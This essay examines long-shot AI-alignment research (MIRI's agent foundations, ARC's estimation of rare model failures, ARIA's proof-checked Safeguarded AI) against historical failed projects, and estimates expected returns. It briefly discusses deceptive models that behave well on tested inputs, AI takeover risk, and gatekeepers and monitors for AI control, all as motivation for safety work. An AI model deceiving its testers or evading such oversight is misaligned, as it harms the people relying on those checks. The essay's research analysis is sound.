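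Suppose the prices imply a 20% chance that each of many distant digits of π is a 7. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who sells 1,000 of these shares collects $200 and pays out about $100. It could keep doing this forever, which the third step rules out. The prices therefore have to approach 10% and stay there until the method has time to calculate the digits.

The method also comes to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that ordinary arithmetic has no contradiction among proofs up to a given length, even a length far beyond anything it could have checked. Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule this out, because the method can assign that probability without proving the claim. Logical induction is an advance on an old problem, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It resembles Shannon's ideal chess player, except that no practical programs have followed it as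 they did in chess. It also covers only one part of the agenda.

### Reviewers' doubts and MIRI's change of course

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research, asked outside experts to review MIRI's work. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It gave MIRI $500,000 that year and another $3.75 million in 2017, the second grant partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. Daniel Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, still had doubts, partly because the agenda had attracted little support among AI researchers.

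Also in 2017, MIRI started a second line of research and kept most of it private. In December 2020 it reported limited progress on that work and said it was looking for more promising paths. In January 2024 it announced that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research from then on, because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. The agent foundations team left MIRI that June to continue independently. MIRI explained that its senior researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough.

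Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before turning to agent foundations, puts more of the blame on other alignment researchers and on funders in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a series of posts on the history of the field. He argues that alignment researchers who preferred practical work on existing models ended up speeding up AI, for example by helping to develop the methods behind ChatGPT. In his view, agent foundations is the only branch of the field that consistently looks for deep new concepts, and funders neglected it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times its grant to MIRI that year.

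Readers disagreed with him on several points. Wei Dai, an early contributor to the field, replied that MIRI had made serious strategic mistakes of its own, such as planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Another early contributor, who loves the subject, saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems companies are now developing. A third reader thought that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics. Ngo's side argued that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. That is true, but the argument cites successes without counting failures, as aysja's did in the dispute over Altair's post.

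Agent foundations stayed small for lack of money, but MIRI's leaders lost confidence after their budget had grown, including a further $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020. They did so mainly because they thought too little time remained, whereas the 2014 agenda had assumed there would be plenty. Ngo now hopes to apply the theory to neural networks that companies will build anyway, instead of using it to design a new kind of AI. This plan suits current AI better, but it has not yet produced a method that developers can use.

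Logicism is the closest historical case to MIRI's agenda. Frege wanted an exact account of what numbers are, much as MIRI wanted an exact account of what a reliable agent is. But Russell showed in a letter to Frege that his axioms were contradictory, while nobody has shown that MIRI's goal is impossible. MIRI's leaders gave up because they expected powerful AI to arrive before they reached it.

### The Alignment Research Center

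ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, returned to lead it in 2026 and gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success. The agenda starts from a developer's need to know how likely a model is to do something catastrophic. The usual method is *sampling*, or running the model on many random inputs and counting the failures. If the model fails once in 10¹⁸ runs, nobody will ever see a failure in testing, but it may still be dangerous if millions of people use it or an attacker can probe it.

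ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of a model's internal structure could help. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, that each has a one-in-a-million chance, and that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three separate chances, but estimating the combined chance directly would take about 10¹⁸.

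In 2025 ARC turned this idea into a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. It states that for every type of network, some mechanistic method estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same compute. The method may use a short explanation of the individual network's structure. ARC expects the method only to match sampling in the worst case, because some networks have little structure to exploit, but hopes it will do much better on trained networks.

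A "mechanistic" method never assumes that untested inputs will turn out like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, someone relying on sampling would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic method counts those hundred results but keeps its earlier estimate for all other inputs, unless it finds a reason for the pattern in the network. This matters for alignment because a deceptive model might behave well on the inputs that people test. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so it has no complete formal statement of the principle.

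### Random networks and small trained ones

The principle holds for at least one important case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. Each neuron in their main experiments adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If the total follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The formula gives this average directly, while sampling needs about 340,000 draws for a typical error of 0.001. The ARC method carries such calculations through the network layer by layer, tracking averages, how neurons vary together, and more complicated departures from a normal distribution.

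In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computing time than sampling by a factor of *n*, the number of neurons in each layer. The proof covers a class of smooth neurons that excludes the kind used in the experiments, and the method works less well on deep networks. ARC has since offered outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes to improve it, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026).

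Unlike random networks, the networks that matter for safety have learned something. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a set of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 adjustable numbers, or *parameters*. Many of them are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Everything, with far less computing than sampling needs |
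| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less everything, at about the same cost as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Some of the neurons |

In the 432-parameter network, ARC found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, and others that track the largest with one number left out. Researchers used this idea to design a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to their design, and they still can't calculate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling can. ARC would consider doing so a major breakthrough, even though the network is far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters.

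Studying a network's finished weights may never be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If the weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would not help, so ARC plans to watch the training process and record new structure as it forms. Its researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate. They have also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, or on defining which behaviour to reward.

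ARC's project most resembles Hilbert's program. Both rest on a sweeping belief that explanations exist, both succeeded early on simplified systems, and both depend on a word, "finitary" or "mechanistic", that their founders illustrated but never defined. Unlike Hilbert, ARC can compare its estimates with sampling on any small network, so an error like the one in Ackermann's proof, which experts missed for years, would probably show up in the first experiment.

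### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer. The "gatekeeper" in his plan was a separate program that would let an AI control an important system only after checking a proof that this was safe. For an electricity grid, the plan has three parts:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the grid behaves, including random events such as faults and changes in demand.
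- A *specification* states what must be true, for example that the chance of a blackout stays below a certain limit.
- A *certificate* is checkable evidence that the AI's way of running the grid meets the specification in the world model.

One kind of certificate, a *barrier function*, gives every state of the grid a danger score. In the simplest version, without random events, the checking program confirms three facts:

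1. The starting state has a score of zero or less.
2. Every blackout state has a score above zero.
3. No step that the controller can take leads from a score of zero or less to a score above zero.

The grid then never reaches a blackout state in the model. As with proof assistants, an AI system can do the search without anyone having to trust it. But the proof covers only what the model includes. A real grid can still fail because of a storm or cyberattack that the modellers left out, so the plan also calls for a monitor that detects when the real grid departs from the model.

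ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine-learning part, it planned to award £18 million to one nonprofit to develop AI systems that could write the models and proofs. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that ordinary models would soon have most of the abilities the £18 million was meant to buy, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He had not considered stopping until a colleague suggested it.

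ARIA then dropped its next funding call, which was for applications in physical systems such as grids. These applications were meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than open access through a chatbot. The plan was based on the possibility that companies would hold back their riskiest models, but they had not. In 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

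In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to the tools. The most ambitious tool is a common mathematical language for describing software, machines and uncertain physical processes together. She compares it to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis of most business databases. Other tools would let thousands of AI agents work on one proof and help people review the specifications. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA can get results sooner. Ammann is now recruiting teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks it. The programme ends in 2027, and she expects other people to develop its most important applications after that.

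Events have supported the decision to cancel. Within a year, AI systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind were writing millions of lines of proofs about real software, as Dalrymple had predicted. But they used existing proof assistants, Rocq and Lean, so ARIA still has to show that its own tools add something. The clearest demonstration would be a guarantee for an AI-controlled grid, because it needs a model of the physical world as well as of a computer, but ARIA has put that off. Existing projects in the area could finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

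Safeguarded AI most resembles Japan's Fifth Generation project. Both are government programmes with fixed end dates that set out to build a common formal language and then prove its worth in applications. But ICOT, which ran the Japanese project, kept building special computers while ordinary ones caught up, whereas ARIA, which runs Safeguarded AI, cancelled its specialized AI systems before anyone had built them.

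## How the projects missed, and how much they can be credited with

The table compares the six historical projects. The years run from the start of a project until people outside it widely used the byproduct. The choice of byproduct and the end date are both rough judgments.

| Project | Headline goal | Why it missed | Main byproduct | Years to wide use | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
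| Logicism | Derive mathematics from logic alone | It needed axioms that critics did not accept as logic | Formal proof without gaps | About 120 (large computer-checked proofs, 2005) | Mathematicians, software developers |
| Hilbert's program | Prove mathematics consistent by finitary means | Gödel showed that no such proof exists | The definition of computability | About 40 (computer science, 1960s) | Computer scientists |
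| Early machine translation | Translate Russian science without human help | Hand-written rules could not choose between meanings | Rough-translation systems such as Systran | 16 (US Air Force, 1970) | Government offices |
| Fifth Generation | Build parallel computers that reason and converse | ICOT never showed that logic was the better approach | Joint research programmes abroad | 2 (ESPRIT, 1984) | European companies and universities |
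| Lisp and logic machines | Run AI programs faster than ordinary computers | Ordinary computers caught up | Compiler and memory-management techniques | 15 to 20 (Java, late 1990s) | Programmers in general |
| Cyc | Write down common sense by hand | Machine reading never replaced typing | People and ideas behind shared web vocabularies | About 30 (Schema.org, 2011 to 2015) | Websites, search engines |

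Few of the people who benefited had funded the work or done it. The benefits took longest to arrive in logic, and the lack of computers explains only part of the delay. *Mathematical Logic in Computer Science* (2018) finds that, outside the theory of computation, logic had little to do with the milestones of early computer science. It dates the first precisely formulated logic of programs to 1969, more than twenty years after the first electronic computers.

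Some projects built on byproducts of earlier ones. Hilbert's early work on consistency stalled partly because his algebraic notation suited it badly, and Zach writes that *Principia* supplied the logical basis he needed. Prolog descends partly from resolution, which Robinson based on Herbrand's theorem, and partly from a system that Colmerauer designed for processing language. According to Körner and colleagues, that system translated Canadian weather reports for many years. Japan's Fifth Generation project therefore began with a language that owed something to both Hilbert's program and machine translation. Adding up the benefits of the six projects separately would count some of them twice.

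### Four ways of missing

Hilbert's goal was impossible as he stated it. A research group can guard against pursuing an impossible goal by having some members look for an impossibility proof while others look for a solution. The search for a solution may also lead to the impossibility proof, as it did when Gödel set out to prove analysis consistent and found his incompleteness theorems. ARC took a similar precaution when it allowed in its plans for networks that may be impossible to analyse.

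Russell and Whitehead derived a great deal of mathematics, but only by assuming the axioms of infinity and reducibility, which undercut the claim that they had used logic alone. People inside a project can easily overlook this kind of failure because they are still proving theorems. Even Hilbert took several years to conclude that the reduction to logic "has not been achieved today and maybe cannot be achieved at all." A safety proof could fail in the same way if researchers keep adding convenient assumptions about how people or attackers behave. They can guard against this by listing the permitted assumptions before they start.

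Machine translation was achievable, but researchers achieved it with a different method from the one the original projects used. The same is arguably true of Cyc's goal, since language models now pass the tests of common sense that Lenat recommended, although they lack the inspectable reasoning he also wanted. Someone who cares about a goal like this should be willing to change methods. A test that applies to any method, such as ALPAC's reading experiment or a set of pronoun puzzles, helps researchers notice when another method works better.

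Lisp and logic machines worked, but a general technology overtook them. ARIA expected the same to happen to the specialized AI systems it had planned to fund, and cancelled them. Before choosing specialized work, a researcher should estimate how long its lead over the general technology will last. Work that gains value as the general technology improves is safer. ARIA tried this in its new plan. Dalrymple wanted to give the programme's proof tools away so that AI companies could train models on them. A proof has to cover every case, so a proof checker would be much harder for a model to cheat than a set of software tests. Better models would in turn make the tools more useful.

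The Fifth Generation project missed in two of these ways. Ordinary computers overtook its hardware. Its planners had also hoped that logic would let computers converse in everyday language, but neural networks achieved this instead.

### How far the bitter lesson applies

Some readers will explain most of these failures with *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build in what they know progress quickly and then plateau, and a rival approach based on search or learning overtakes them. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

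Machine translation fits this account well, except that IBM's statistical method needed a large supply of translated text as well as computation. Faster computers alone would therefore not have rescued the field in 1966.

Cyc fits Sutton's claim about learning, since language models learned from text much of what Lenat's team had typed in. But Sutton names search as the other method that keeps improving with more computation, and in Cyc general search failed, while hand-built reasoners did the useful work. General search failed because the number of possible arguments grows so quickly with each step. If an argument can continue in ten ways at each step, a thousand times more computation lets a blind search look only three steps further. Sutton describes cases in which a general method won but doesn't count general methods that failed to scale, so his essay can't show how often such failures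 happen.

ICOT planned for much faster computers, as Sutton later advised, but used the speed to run rules that people had written, which faster hardware did not improve.

The Lisp and logic machines were attempts to supply more computation, which is what Sutton recommends, and their designers had not built in any knowledge of chess or chemistry. They lost to general-purpose computers because those had larger sales and better compilers, so they should not count as another example of his lesson. That lesson is about methods and can't be used to predict which chips will win. Sutton mentions that the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used special hardware, and today's neural networks run on graphics processors.

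Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" does not fit logicism or Hilbert's program. More computation helps to find a solution once someone has defined what counts as one, but it cannot find a proof that does not exist or settle whether the axiom of infinity belongs to logic. AI models trained by general methods now write most of the largest formal proofs, which is the sort of success Sutton would expect. But people designed the formal languages and checkers by hand, and the models use these tools instead of replacing them.

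### Would computability have come anyway?

A project deserves less credit for a byproduct if someone else would soon have produced it. In the post *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if several people made a discovery independently, none of them changed the course of science very much. A reader replied that a neglected discovery may not have changed much either. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity went unnoticed for decades until several scientists rediscovered them.

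By Wentworth's standard, someone was bound to define computability. In *Propositions as Types*, Wadler compares the definitions by Gödel, Church and Turing to three buses that turn up at once after a wait of two thousand years.

Emil Post, a logician in New York, had started earlier than any of them. Urquhart (2008), in *Emil Post*, traces his interest in logic to a seminar on *Principia* at Columbia University. In 1920 and 1921, at Princeton, Post looked for a mechanical method to determine whether any given formula is a theorem of *Principia*. He began by reducing its rules to much simpler ones that only rearrange strings of symbols. One of his simplest systems works like this:

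1. Take a string of 0s and 1s, and note its first symbol.
2. Remove the first three symbols.
3. Add 00 at the end if the first symbol was 0, or 1101 if it was 1.
4. Repeat.

The string 1010 becomes 01101, then 0100, then 000, then 00, and soon nothing is left. Every string Post tried either ran out or began to repeat, but he could not prove that this always happens. Stillwell (2004) wrote in *Emil Post and His Anticipation of Gödel and Turing* that, as far as he knew, the question was still open. Post realized that simplifying the rules of *Principia* had given him a smaller system that was just as hard to predict.

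By his own later account, Emil Post concluded in 1921 that no mechanical method can solve the general problem, and therefore that no consistent formal system can prove every mathematical truth. Gödel published his theorem ten years later. In 1936, independently of Turing, Post published a description of a computing machine almost identical to Turing's. Urquhart writes that Hilbert's program influenced most of the other leading logicians of the time more or less directly, whereas Post worked out his own problems after reading *Principia*. The theory of computability could therefore have been developed without Hilbert's program.

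But Post's 1921 discovery had no effect on anyone else for many years. An attack of manic-depressive illness interrupted his work, and he did not publish the results. He met Gödel in 1938 and wrote to him afterwards that he would have proved Gödel's theorem in 1921 "had I been Gödel." When he submitted his results in 1941, the journal rejected them. Illness was probably the main reason he did not publish earlier, but few American mathematicians then considered logic respectable. Gödel, by contrast, announced his theorem to people who had worked on the problem for years and could see at once why it mattered.

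The definitions by Gödel, Church and Turing are also weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be. Gödel rejected Church's definition, Church challenged him to suggest something better, and Gödel then proposed his own in lectures at Princeton. All three were working on questions that Hilbert's school had made precise, and Hilbert's decision problem gave them their reason to look for a definition.

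Hilbert's program probably brought the definition of computability forward by some years and supplied the people who could use it. Without it, Post or somebody like him would have published eventually, and programmers in the 1950s would have noticed that they could not always tell whether their code would stop. A definition in the 1930s is harder to imagine if neither Hilbert's program nor *Principia* had existed, so the two failed projects deserve more credit together than either does alone.

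### Would types have come anyway?

Programming languages owe less to Russell than the shared word "type" suggests. Martini (2015), in *Several Types of Types in Programming Languages*, searched early manuals for the word. The 1956 Fortran manual distinguished whole numbers from numbers with a decimal point, but called this a difference of "mode". Algol's designers adopted "type" at a meeting in Zurich in 1958, although neither draft proposal had used it. Martini found no sign that they took it from logic. Alan Perlis, who took part, said that logic and programming both "dipped into the English language and came up with the same word." Compilers had to know how much memory a value needed and which machine instructions to use, so programmers would have invented types anyway.

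The early proof checkers were also mostly independent of each other. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022) write in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* that the groups developing them exchanged ideas more widely only in the 1980s.

Pairs of logicians and computer scientists even discovered the same type systems separately. Roger Hindley and Robin Milner each found a method for working out a program's types automatically. Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds each extended Church's theory to let one function work for every type. Wadler takes these coincidences as a sign that some parts of programming are discovered rather than designed. But both pairs built on types for functions, which Church and Curry had developed in logic, so their agreement does not show what would have happened without that earlier work.

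Thierry Coquand describes similarly mixed origins in *Some remarks about Dependent Type Theory*. In 1984 and 1985 he combined de Bruijn's notation with Girard's system, which Girard had created to solve a problem in logic. The result became the basis of Rocq and, through it, of Lean. De Bruijn had taken one of his central ideas from Algol, where a variable exists only inside the block of code that declares it. He treated the assumptions in a proof the same way. One of the first theorems Coquand tried in his system came from Frege's book of 1879.

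Without logicism, programmers would still have types, but they might not have had Lean or Rocq, which use the same rules to check programs and proofs. Logicism therefore deserves very little credit for types in everyday programming, but some for the design of those two systems, in addition to its credit for formal proof itself.

### What went with large and small byproducts

Any pattern drawn from only six projects whose results are already known is suggestive at best. Still, the projects with the largest byproducts had precise goals. Frege and Hilbert wrote down exactly what they wanted to prove, so Russell and Gödel could show what was wrong, and others built on the refutations. Open publication also helped. Warren's published design for Prolog compilers spread to nearly every later Prolog system, whereas Post's unpublished results didn't help the logicians who needed them.

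Comparing Cyc with Schema.org shows the value of outside users most clearly, because Guha worked on both. *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web*, by Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, reports that the web vocabulary grew from 297 categories in 2011 to 638 four years later. By then 31.3% of the pages in a sample of 10 billion used it. Its designers tested one of its formats on people who run websites, and they left the search engines to do the difficult work, such as recognizing that two sites mean the same singer. They published simple versions early, added detail when users asked for it, and removed terms that nobody used. The paper also says that the categories are meant to help people browse, not to represent common sense as Cyc's do. Good design was only part of the reason for the vocabulary's success, since Google, Microsoft and Yahoo backed it and websites that used it got more informative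 entries in search results.

Cyc had hardly any outside users who could report which of its assertions were useful. Secrecy and a lack of outside tests also limited what others could learn from its failure. MIRI's private research likewise gave outsiders little to build on.

There are exceptions in both directions. The Georgetown demonstration of 1954 gave a misleading picture of what the program could do, yet its publicity helped start a field. Cyc was secretive, but Guha took what he had learned there to other companies. ICOT published its work and gave its software away, but few people outside the project used it. Automath had a precise language, published descriptions and a complete translation of a textbook on the foundations of analysis. But *Designing a Theorem Prover* describes it as "hardly appreciated in its day", and about seventeen years passed before Coquand built on it.

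## What a record of failures can say about expected returns

The expected return on a long shot is the value of its headline goal multiplied by the chance of reaching it, plus the expected value of its byproducts. The historical cases seem at first to supply that chance. Logicism, Hilbert's program, early machine translation, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc all missed their headline goals. This count excludes the Lisp and logic machines because they ran AI programs faster than ordinary computers for a few years, and because ICOT's logic machines are already counted as part of the Fifth Generation project.

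A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a count into a probability. If s of n past attempts succeeded, the next attempt has a chance of

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no successes in five attempts, this gives 1/7, or about 14%. The rule never gives zero, because it begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. It also hides how little five cases can establish. If the true success rate is p, five misses in a row have probability (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 5% when

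p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

By the usual 95% standard, then, five misses are compatible with any success rate up to about 45%.

The five projects are not a fair sample, because they were picked for having failed. They would all be failures whether the true success rate was 1% or 90%, so counting them gives no information about the rate. The estimate from Laplace's rule should therefore stay at 1/2, its value before any data, which expresses only ignorance and is not a forecast.

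Laplace's rule also treats the cases as independent, but Hilbert built on *Principia*, and Cyc began at an organization created as an American response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Early machine translation, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc also all assumed that people could write down by hand the rules or knowledge a machine needs, so one mistake may largely explain three failures. If the five cases provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, Laplace's rule gives 1/4 and the upper limit rises to 78%.

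### Three long shots that paid off

Someone who wanted a more cheerful estimate could add some successes, of which mathematics, physics and AI each offer a famous one.

In 1949 the mathematician André Weil published a set of conjectures about counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. For example, y² = x³ + x + 1 has 8 solutions if x and y run from 0 to 4 and the two sides only need to leave the same remainder after division by 5. Mathematicians already knew that if a prime p replaces 5, the number of solutions for curves like this one differs from p by at most 2√p. Weil conjectured that similar limits hold for equations in any number of unknowns. He suggested that a proof might come from topology, the study of shapes, although nobody had a version that worked for finite systems. Alexander Grothendieck and his colleagues built one in the 1960s, and it took thousands of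 pages. In 1973 Grothendieck's former student Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest conjecture, by a different route from the one Grothendieck had planned.

In 1972, Rainer Weiss of MIT worked out the main sources of noise for a detector like LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory. A passing gravitational wave would change the length of one of LIGO's four-kilometre arms by a few thousandths of the width of a proton, and some astronomers opposed spending so much to look for it. The first version of LIGO ran from 2002 to 2010 and detected no gravitational waves. An improved version detected two merging black holes in September 2015, after the US National Science Foundation had spent about $1.1 billion.

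The third case is neural networks. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples, and the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see and write. Interest collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of such networks in 1969. A few researchers carried on, and in 2012 AlexNet's results convinced many others that neural networks were worth pursuing.

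With these three added, there are three successes in eight attempts, and Laplace's rule gives (3 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 40%. Adding ten successes instead of three would give 65%. The estimate depends on how many successes the author looks up, so 40% is no more reliable than 14%.

The three successes show that whether a long shot looks like a failure depends on when it is judged. A historian sorting long shots in 1975 would have put neural networks among the failures, and a sceptic could have put LIGO there in 2010. Weil's conjectures and LIGO also had encouraging evidence before they succeeded. The conjectures had already been proved for curves, and by the end of the 1970s astronomers had observed a pair of stars losing energy at the rate that gravitational waves would explain. Neural networks had much less such evidence for most of their history.

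### Research grants and large construction projects

A proper success rate requires someone to sample projects without regard to how they turned out. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds ambitious academic research, has come close to this. ERC Executive Agency's *The ERC pioneering years* (2024) describes a review of a random sample of about 40% of the completed projects from its first seven years of funding. Panels of outside scientists, none of whom had taken part in the original decision about a project they reviewed, sorted the results into four groups:

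| Result | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Scientific breakthrough | 20% |
| Major scientific advance | 58% |
| Incremental contribution | 20% |
| No appreciable contribution | 2% |

The panels judged about 65% of the projects to have been high-risk and high-gain. These projects included 83% of the breakthroughs, so roughly 26% of them led to a breakthrough, compared with about 10% of the rest. However, the panels made these judgments after they knew the results, and it is easier to call a project high-gain once it has succeeded. Among the weak projects, the panels named overambition more often than any other specific fault.

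The 20% breakthrough rate measures something different from Laplace's 14%, although the two figures are close. The ERC panels judged how much a project had contributed to science, which could be a great deal even if the project hadn't done what it promised. Hilbert's program missed its headline goal but would surely count as a breakthrough under the ERC's definition, which includes tools that change how a whole field works.

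The ERC's sample may also leave out the riskiest ideas, because it contains only funded projects. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Reinhilde Veugelers and colleagues, who found that applicants with a record of risky research were less likely to win ERC grants.

Between 1990 and 2006, the US National Science Foundation tried to avoid that problem by letting its staff award small grants for exploratory research without outside review. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, examined the results of 4,972 grants averaging about $54,000. They had expected significant results from about 10% of the projects and spectacular ones from about 1%. They linked more than 10% to "transformative" results, including early work on reading DNA by passing it through tiny pores.

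Wagner and Alexander took the high success rate as a sign that staff had avoided real risks, since a high-risk programme should succeed in only a few cases. Staff had also spent far less on these grants than the rules allowed. The rate may also have been high because the standard for success was loose. The study had no control group and relied on citations and on the opinions of the people who had received or awarded the money.

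Bent Flyvbjerg applies a stricter test to large projects, asking whether they delivered what their planners promised. In a 2023 book with Dan Gardner, he reported on more than 16,000 projects, from railways to computer systems. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the forecast benefits. These figures are a good reason to distrust any research group's timetable. Cyc needed more than thirteen times the effort that Lenat's team had estimated, which would be extreme even among Flyvbjerg's cases. But people planning a project such as a railway almost always know that it can be built. The data are therefore more relevant to ARIA's schedule for its software tools than to ARC's conjecture, which may be false.

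None of these sources reports how often research projects reach a headline goal that their founders considered unlikely. Nobody seems to have collected a fair sample of such projects, which would be hard because obscure failures leave few records.

### Christiano's estimate for ARC

In August 2026 Paul Christiano published an estimate of this kind for his own organization, ARC, giving it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The agenda assumes that every regular pattern in a computation has an explanation, which he considers very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern, to which he gives less than an even chance. Including some smaller benefits, he thought ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent,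 for example from 20% to 19.6%.

His figure corresponds roughly to a product of four numbers:

reduction in risk = R × p × f × a

- R is the risk of takeover without ARC's work, here 20%.
- p is the chance that ARC succeeds, here 10%.
- f is the fraction of the takeover risk that success would remove.
- a is the share of that success that depends on ARC doing the work now, since someone else might do it later.

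Christiano gave no numbers for the last two. A reduction of 0.4 percentage points requires f × a to be 0.2, because 20% × 10% × 0.2 = 0.4%. This would be the case if success removed half of the risk and 40% of the success depended on ARC's present work. With the other inputs fixed, different chances of success give these results:

| Chance of success | Reduction in risk (percentage points) | Remaining risk |
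|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 19.96% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 19.80% |
| 10% (Christiano) | 0.40 | 19.60% |
| 14% (Laplace, five failures) | 0.56 | 19.44% |

When inputs are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result, so the input that matters most is the one with the greatest uncertainty relative to its size. Here that is probably the chance of success, which a reasonable person could put at 14% or well below 1%. The historical cases do little to narrow this range and provide no evidence about R.

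The historical cases are more useful for estimating *a*, the share that depends on ARC. Emil Post's unpublished work suggests that someone would have defined computability without Hilbert's program, though probably later. A ten-year delay would hardly have mattered there, but in alignment it could decide the outcome, so *a* might be higher for ARC than for most of the historical projects.

The fraction f also deserves more attention than it usually gets. Christiano estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's agenda as a backup for that case. But he thinks a takeover could also happen because developers apply workable methods badly, and ARC's success would help less with that. Some readers of his announcement also objected that developers who understood exactly how a model works would still have to decide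 which behaviour to call harmful.

His inputs have already changed. In the November interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. Success is more valuable when the risk is higher, but having less time makes it less likely. If R rose to 50% and p fell to 5%, with f × a still at 0.2, the reduction would be 0.5 percentage points, close to the original figure.

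Christiano's announcement was also an appeal for job applicants, and his 10% is an inside view from someone with a reason to be hopeful. But it is an unusually modest number for the head of a project to publish, and he explained enough of his reasoning for others to replace the parts they doubt.

### Adding the byproducts

Byproducts can go into the same formula:

reduction in risk = R × (p × f × a + q × b)

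Here q is the chance that the project leaves a byproduct useful for alignment, and b is the fraction of the risk that the byproduct removes. If q is 50%, b is 0.4% and R is 20%, byproducts contribute 0.04 percentage points. That would double the value of a project with a 1% chance of success but add only a tenth to the value of one with a 10% chance. Christiano's figure already includes some smaller benefits, so adding the full term to his 0.4 would count them twice.

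Selection also distorts any estimate of q from the six historical projects. All six left byproducts, but historians remember failed projects partly because of what came out of them. The grant studies are a better guide, and they indicate that byproducts of some kind are common in ambitious research. The ERC panels found that about 60% of projects had developed new methods or instruments to a significant or exceptional extent, and 53% of the American grant holders told Wagner and Alexander that they had developed new techniques or tools.

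The value of a byproduct for alignment, b, is much harder to estimate. The six projects' main byproducts mostly helped people with other aims, and some took decades to become widely used. A byproduct could also increase the risk, which would make b negative. One reader pointed out to Christiano that a compact explanation of how a model does something clever might help developers build more capable models.

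### Three views of what to fund

Christiano takes the first view, that long shots are worth funding for the small chance that they succeed. Most current methods try to influence what a model learns or to catch it misbehaving. Much of his case is that methods within each group are likely to fail together, so a backup that fails for different reasons is worth more than its own odds suggest. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, it has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which limits the cost. And a funder can back several long shots. Ten independent projects with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, but only about a 10% chance if each project's odds are 1%.

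Critics can reply that enormous stakes make almost any small probability look worth funding. Cutting the risk of a worldwide catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points would justify a budget far larger than ARC's. But the same is true of nearly all safety work that helps even slightly, so the size of the stakes can't decide which project to choose. That requires comparing each project's chance of success multiplied by its benefit, and nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance until many such projects have finished.

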